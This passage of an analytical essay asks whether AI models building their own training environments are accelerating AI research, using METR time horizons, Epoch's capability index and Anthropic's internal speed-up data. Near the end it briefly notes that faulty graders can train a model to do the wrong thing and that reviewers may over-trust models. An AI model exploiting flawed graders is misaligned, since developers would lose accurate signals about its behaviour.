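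In May 2026, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, about three doublings short of the 24-hour marker. Models would reach the marker in about 12 months, in spring 2027, if each doubling takes four months, or in about 21 months, in early 2028, if each takes seven. Both dates are earlier than Greenblatt expected. They do not depend much on the exact length of the job, because a 48-hour marker would require only one more doubling.

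Newer models are harder to place on this scale. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes part of the difficulty to METR having few very long tasks and often having to guess how long people would need for them. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval is wider than the three doublings that separate Mythos Preview from the marker.

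A time horizon measured on self-contained tasks may also be the wrong thing to extrapolate. Such tasks come with an instruction and a way to score the result, both of which an environment builder has to create. The builder also has to judge what the current model needs to practise, and may not find out whether the environment was any good until after training.

OpenAI's records of its own research work, as described in the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), suggest that this makes a large difference. The company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. They succeeded in 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 29% of those that involved building training or evaluation environments.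 If such a building job had eight equally hard steps, a 29% success rate would correspond to 86% reliability per step, and an 80% success rate would require 97%.

OpenAI cautions that employees may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. Its staff still considered themselves better than the models at judging code and data quality. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data of this kind that extrapolated METR horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, and that the gap is growing.

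In another respect, the marker may be too strict, because a developer that can easily discard failures does not need an 80% success rate. With the checker described earlier, a 29% success rate would leave about a fifth of the accepted environments faulty, and training might still work if the faults were unrelated. AI systems may also be able to do the coding part of the job sooner, since Greenblatt gives much longer time horizons for easily checked software.

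Performance would not jump when a model's 80% horizon reached 24 hours. On a three-day job, a model with an 80% horizon of 20 hours would fail only slightly more often than one with a horizon of 24 hours.

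## What measured AI progress shows so far

Public benchmarks show AI progress speeding up once, in 2024. METR's study of Anthropic's internal data suggests that the company's own progress sped up again from about October 2025. Neither speedup shows that the environment loop is operating. The first came as developers adopted large-scale RL, but people could have built the training environments by hand. METR attributes most of the second to AI, but its estimate covers every use of AI in research, not just building environments.

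### Time horizons

The doubling time of METR's time horizons depends heavily on where the trend line starts. The table shows doubling times for the 50% horizon, based on the revised estimates METR (2026) released in January.

| Start of the trend line | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2019 | About 196 days |
| 2023 | 131 days |
| 2024 | 89 days |

Superexponential growth would produce this pattern, but so would a single increase in the growth rate. If horizons had doubled every seven months until the end of 2023 and every three months since, a trend line starting in 2023 would cover one slow year and two fast ones, and its doubling time would fall somewhere in between. Epoch AI found that growth in METR's series sped up by 40% in October 2024, just after the first reasoning models came out. These models are trained with RL to work through a problem at length before answering.

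In March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted its data much better than a hyperbola, a superexponential curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still relies on this comparison, but the data end before most of the fast period, and METR did not test gentler kinds of superexponential growth.

The newer data are too imprecise to show whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives three examples: Claude Opus 3 could handle four-minute software tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could handle tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could handle 12-hour tasks a year after that. These figures imply that task length doubled every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second. But METR's confidence interval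 for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the doubling time in the second year could be anywhere from 2.2 to 6.6 months.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had reached that limit when METR added it in May 2026. The series is therefore least reliable for the newest models, where the effects of a strengthening loop would be clearest.

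METR's tasks also resemble training environments, because they are self-contained, clearly specified and scored automatically. METR found that models do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. Better environments would probably raise scores on METR's kind of task first, so METR's time horizon could exaggerate the loop's effect on other work.

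### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI is less limited by a maximum score, because it combines over fifty benchmarks and Epoch AI can add harder ones. Each additional point requires about the same percentage increase in software efficiency, so exponential progress appears as a straight line and superexponential progress would curve upwards.

Epoch AI reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. It also reports that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without the new reasoning training. The score rose from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra's 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

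A newer result may break the pattern. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, used Epoch AI's data to put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026, which would raise the pace since GPT-5 to about 19 points a year. But one model is weak evidence, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for a model's score often spans three to five points, and each refit of the index can shift older scores by a few points.

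The growth model predicts a straight line both without a loop and after a loop with a gain below 1 has settled. A single bend could come from a new training method or from a burst of automation that then levelled off. A curve that kept steepening for years would be better evidence of a self-sustaining loop, but rapidly growing budgets could also cause such steepening.

One clue to the cause of the 2024 acceleration is that progress sped up on only three of the four measures Epoch AI examined. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress there may not have accelerated because recent RL training has not focused on that kind of work. If so, practice in environments contributed to the acceleration on the other three measures. This evidence is weak, because Epoch AI had only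 about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. It also doesn't show who built the environments, so it supports the view that RL matters but not that a loop exists.

### A second acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence of a more recent speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR tracked Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on the company's own version of the ECI. According to Globaia's summary, scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. The size of the speed-up depends on the models and method used.

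| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, released and internal | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Other companies' models added | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

METR's 1.9 is higher than the Haiku card's 1.7 mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae reports. Three of these finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi notes that the public models alone would also fit a different explanation, in which Mythos was a single step up and progress otherwise continued at its old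 rate. The internal models make that explanation less plausible.

Lorica's summary of METR's report in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives the lower figure of 1.4. METR has two possible explanations for it. If Anthropic trailed the frontier in 2025, some of its later speed-up was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. But if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, including those models makes the speed-up look too small.

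METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, mostly to AI helping researchers rather than working entirely alone. It thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

Anthropic was more cautious in public, reporting in August 2026 that AI had substantially sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and judged this more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its review of the report, METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning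 threshold for automated research.

In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, although thezvi notes that it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. This is compatible with METR's finding, because the overall pace could double without AI alone doubling it. If the overall pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (if its contribution multiplies with the others) or 1.8 times as fast (if it adds to them).

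Even an AI-driven speed-up doesn't have to keep growing. According to Globaia, writers at the newsletter Scheme argue that a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a loop does. They suggest one larger training run might explain much of the jump, leaving a real speed-up of 1.2 to 1.5 times. METR's conclusion about compute counts against that, but outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

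Data from 2027 should make the two cases easier to tell apart. If the current pace holds, AI will make about two years' worth of progress that year, measured at the earlier rate. If each gain speeds up the next, it will make four to five years' worth, according to a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic's index would rise by about 30 points in the first case and 60 to 75 in the second, if the benchmarks are still hard enough to measure gains that large.

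Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also promised a company report on the pace of progress, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Developers' figures on automation

Most other evidence about AI's role comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. It also says the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. According to Anthropic, the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

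METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) concluded from the eightfold increase in code that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming each line was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. His assumption is doubtful because Anthropic's staff also use Claude for work they would otherwise have left undone. In one case, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce a type of software error, which its supervisor thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but people had not considered them worth four years of an engineer's time.

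Staff surveys give still larger figures. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported was the median answer from 130 research employees in March 2026. By October, the average answer in informal polls was about twelvefold with the newest internal model. The surveys differ in method, and neither measures how fast the whole company moves. In its May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's survey for its sample size, its question framing and the difficulty people have judging how much AI helps them.

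An index that Anthropic published in September 2026 comes closer to measuring the work of developing AI models. The company divided this work into 378 kinds of task and rated AI's part in each from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation). Claude "leads" a task if it takes a high-level request and does most of the work, and a person approves the result. The share of work that Claude led rose from 1% in March to 3% in April, 12% in May, 14% in June, 22% in July and 26% in August, but no task was fully automated.

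Claude also made the ratings. When Anthropic compared them with ratings by its staff, they matched exactly 59% of the time and came within one level 97% of the time. Two employees rating the same task gave the same rating only 35% of the time. This is reassuring, but the index measures who does the work, not how much faster it goes. A task that Claude leads may still wait for a person's approval or for computing time.

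Anthropic also tested whether Claude's research judgement was improving, which would matter for choosing what a model should practise. For each of 129 moments when a researcher had pursued a poor direction, it asked Claude for a better next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion over the researcher's actual next step 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. When the researcher's next step was strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models are getting better at spotting a bad direction, but this is far from showing that they choose as well as people.

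In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does clearly specified tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities.

Naam, by contrast, reads OpenAI's internal data as showing that the length of research task its agents can complete has stayed flat. That reading is hard to reconcile with the agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours, which has doubled since March. But the rate was still below 50%, and the mix of tasks may have changed, so the figures don't clearly support either a rapid acceleration or a standstill.

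None of these figures isolates what AI-built environments add to progress. The closest is Epoch AI's map of 62 research and engineering tasks, which Globaia reproduces. On that map, AI already leads in generating training data, while people still choose what to work on and use AI only to help them think. Epoch AI calls the ratings best guesses. They also cover all training data, including plain text, so they don't show AI's share of the work of building environments and graders. OpenAI's 29% success rate on environment-building jobs is more specific, but it doesn't show how much new models learn from the resulting environments.

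### Why the cause is hard to identify

As models improved, compute, spending and staff grew, and algorithms improved too. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. Better models helped to earn that money, which can buy more chips, researchers and human-built environments.

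This is less of a problem for one company, where METR found that compute had not started growing faster. But steady growth in compute still contributes to the underlying pace, and the remaining speed-up could come from AI help with code, experiments, data or environments. METR saw Anthropic's figures on efficiency in pre-training and in RL, which might help to separate these sources, but the public report gives no breakdown.

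The growth model gives a rough idea of how small the environment loop's share could be. If AI help makes progress 1.7 times as fast and growth has settled at its new rate, the loop gain for all of AI research is about 0.41. If environment-building accounts for a third of that, its gain is about 0.14, which makes progress 16% faster. If it accounts for a tenth, progress is about 4% faster. On an index that was rising 15 points a year, these speedups would add 2.4 and 0.6 points a year. Both are smaller than the usual uncertainty in a single model's score.

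A small change in another factor could also hide the loop. If staff, chips and other outside inputs together triple each year, a slowdown to about 2.6-fold growth would cancel an environment loop with a gain of 0.14, and the trend would stay straight. Rising difficulty could also cancel it. A steady trend is therefore consistent both with no loop and with a loop that is all that prevents a slowdown.

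For the same reason, an acceleration could come entirely from outside inputs. If those inputs grew about 3.6-fold instead of tripling, progress would speed up as much as it would with that loop. Longer records of overall progress help identify the cause only if companies also publish how each input changed.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Data on environments would be much more informative than another year of general benchmark scores.

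| Measure | Sign of a working loop | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Human hours per accepted environment | Falls with each model, at equal quality | Simpler environments or less careful checks |
| Share accepted without human edits | Rises while the standard stays the same | Reviewers trust the models too much |
| Gain on unfamiliar tests at fixed compute | Grows as newer models build the environments | A better learning algorithm |
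| Spending on human data suppliers, relative to RL compute | Falls while training remains as effective | Companies hire their own experts |

The gain on unfamiliar tests matters most, because fewer human hours and fewer edits would show that models do more of the building, but not that their successors learn more. A company could test whether they do by running the comparison of designers suggested for SPADE on successive generations of its own models, with compute and the learning algorithm held fixed. If models learned more from each generation's environments than from the previous generation's, the loop would be working. For the loop to contribute to acceleration, its gains would also have to avoid shrinking too quickly.

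Anthropic says that Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude judged success, and the sessions cover coding in general rather than building environments in particular. A similar figure for environments would have to come from reviewers who also looked for faulty graders, since an environment that needs no edits can still train a model to do the wrong thing.

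A count of human hours should include time spent checking as well as building, since Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as models wrote more code. Barber and Denain report prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, which can be compared with later prices, but prices could also fall because suppliers compete or because the tasks are easier.

In its note on feedback from AI to AI research, METR says the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, and points to a list of data that companies could release. A comparison at fixed compute would address that link for environments, and a company could publish the gains without revealing the environments or how to build them.

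Spending on people is easier for outsiders to follow. Greenblatt estimates that AI companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data, which gives a rough level but not a trend. Revenue at Mercor, Surge and Turing, which supply human expertise for training, would help only alongside figures on how much training the experts' work supports. If a company tripled its spending on these suppliers while its RL compute grew fivefold, the human cost per unit of training would fall by 40%. A supplier can therefore grow quickly even while models take over a larger share of the work. Spending on suppliers can also fall without a company relying any less on people, if it brings its experts in-house.
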